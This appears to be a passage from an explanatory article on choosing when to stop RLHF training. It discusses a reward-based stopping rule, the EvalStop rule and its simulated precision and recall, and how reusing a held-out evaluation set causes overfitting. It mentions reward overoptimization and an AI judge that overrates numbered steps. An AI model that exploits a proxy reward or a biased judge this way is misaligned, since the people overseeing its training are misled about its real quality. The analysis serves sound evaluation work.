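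The researchers tested the rule with three models of up to 1 billion parameters, each trained separately on three sets of maths problems. Each training set had 12 comparisons, one for each model on each of four benchmarks, and the rule had the best or joint best result in 6, 9 and 5 of them respectively. In one of its clearest successes, the rule selected a checkpoint that solved 56.7% of the problems from a 2023 school competition, compared with 50.0% for the checkpoint with the highest average training reward and 52.5% for the one that did best on validation questions. That benchmark has only 50 problems, so the lead over validation is about two problems, averaged over three training runs.

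The signal comes entirely from the training reward. This did little harm in the experiment, because the reward was for correct answers to maths problems, which is hard for a policy to earn without improving. With a learned reward model, the rule could even make things worse, because the answers a policy is unsure about may be unusual ones, which a reward model is also more likely to misjudge.

The rule's scores are also noisy because they can depend on few questions. Each training step uses eight questions, so 100 steps provide 800, and the 3% setting that Nguyen and colleagues recommend for weaker models keeps only 24 of them. They chose each model's percentage based on the model's accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks, so the results on that benchmark are slightly circular.

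### EvalStop: two falls in a row

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an outside signal, the score on a downstream evaluation such as a benchmark or a set of held-out preferences. It stops training when the score drops twice in a row and keeps the checkpoint with the best score so far.

The rule was tested in a simulation of a computing cluster that handles 200 fine-tuning jobs, 80% of them RLHF. In 60% of the RLHF runs, true quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell, as in the gold-model experiments. In the other 40%, it kept rising. The rule used only noisy evaluation scores, usually taken after every 15% of training.

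| Rule | Share of stopped runs that were overoptimizing (precision) | Share of overoptimizing runs that it stopped (recall) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| EvalStop | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the false-alarm rate as the share of healthy RLHF runs that a rule stops, but their figures don't fit that description, because the first rule stops every RLHF run and so should have a rate of 100%. The calculation evidently includes the other fine-tuning jobs, which EvalStop does not stop. Among healthy RLHF runs, EvalStop's rate works out at about 2.3%, which is still low.

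EvalStop did worse with noisier evaluations. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, which the researchers consider the top of the realistic range, precision was 91% and recall was 89%. At 0.12, precision fell to 81% and recall to 70%. Precision also depends on how common overoptimization is. When only 20% of RLHF runs overoptimized, precision was 89%. If 5% did and the false-alarm rate among healthy runs stayed the same, precision would be about 63%.

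The simulation's healthy runs favored the rule because their quality never stopped rising. Real runs often level off. If quality is flat and the score varies only through noise, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order, and any four have a 29% chance of including three consecutive falling scores and triggering a stop. A mistaken stop does little harm if the run has finished improving, but it loses later gains if the plateau is temporary.

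Waiting for two falls also delays stopping. If quality peaks at 60% of training, the first fall appears at 75% and the second at 90%. EvalStop therefore saved only 10% of the planned computing time. Evaluating after every 5% of training raised the saving to 24%.

The simulated scores were true quality plus random noise, so the simulation can test whether the rule detects a decline in a trustworthy score, but not whether a real evaluation is trustworthy. If the home-repair team's evaluation uses an AI judge that overrates numbered steps, the score may keep rising, and EvalStop would then let the run continue. The researchers have not yet tried the rule on records of real training runs.

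### How a held-out evaluator wears out

Even a good outside signal becomes less useful the more a team consults it. Each score carries a little information about the particular prompts in the evaluation set, and a team that acts on the scores gradually fits its model to those prompts. Scoring ten checkpoints from each of ten runs means 100 checks. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that this kind of reuse can easily lead to overfitting, even though nobody trains on the held-out data.

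How quickly it happens depends on whether the team decides what to check in advance. Suppose each check is an average of n scores between 0 and 1. The chance that one such average is off by more than t is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. With k candidates fixed in advance, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most k times as large. Because the exponential shrinks so quickly, a small increase in t makes up for a large increase in k. When the team chooses each candidate after seeing earlier scores, this argument no longer works, and the errors can grow much faster:

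$$\text{fixed in advance: } \sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{adaptive: up to } \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

These formulas leave out constants, so they only indicate the scale of the error. With 100 checks on 2,000 prompts, the first gives √(4.6/2,000), or about 5 percentage points, and the second gives √(100/2,000), or about 22 points.

An extreme example shows where the difference comes from. Imagine 100 models that answer 2,000 yes-or-no questions by guessing. The best of them will score about 52.8% by luck, an ordinary case of the winner's curse. But a team that sees all 100 scores can get a higher score by reversing the answers of every model that scored below 50%, then combining all 100 by majority vote. After the reversal, each model is right slightly more often than wrong on these questions, and the vote adds up those small advantages. The combined model scores about 57.1%, but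 it would still get 50% on new questions.

A team can unintentionally produce a similar effect by keeping every small change that raises the held-out score. Real development fits the evaluation set less efficiently than this example does, so the error will often be well below the adaptive limit. It's hard to know how far below, because that depends on how strongly earlier scores influenced each decision.

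A team can keep a held-out set reliable for longer by revealing less about it. The 2015 paper introduces Thresholdout, an algorithm that compares a result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only the training result. If they differ, it reports the held-out result with random noise added and reduces the analyst's budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of misleading results such a scheme can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set.

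That is still a large improvement over unrestricted access. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes an efficient method that needs data in proportion to the square root of the number of checks, and reports that this is nearly the best any efficient method can do for arbitrary questions. A hundred times as many checks would need about ten times as much data, instead of a hundred times.

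These guarantees cover only chance variation in which prompts are in the set. Removing an evaluator's systematic bias would take a different judge, preferably a human one.

The team should therefore keep a final test set for the result it reports and not use that set for stopping, tuning or selection. During development, it can use the second signal as often as it likes. It then fixes the model and the scoring method and has people compare answers to the final prompts once. With 2,000 independent comparisons, a single win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points and needs no correction for earlier checks. *The Generic Holdout* recommends a similar division for science, with adaptive methods for finding hypotheses and a separate set for confirming them before publication. If the team changes the model because the result is disappointing, it has used the test set for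 selection and needs a new one.
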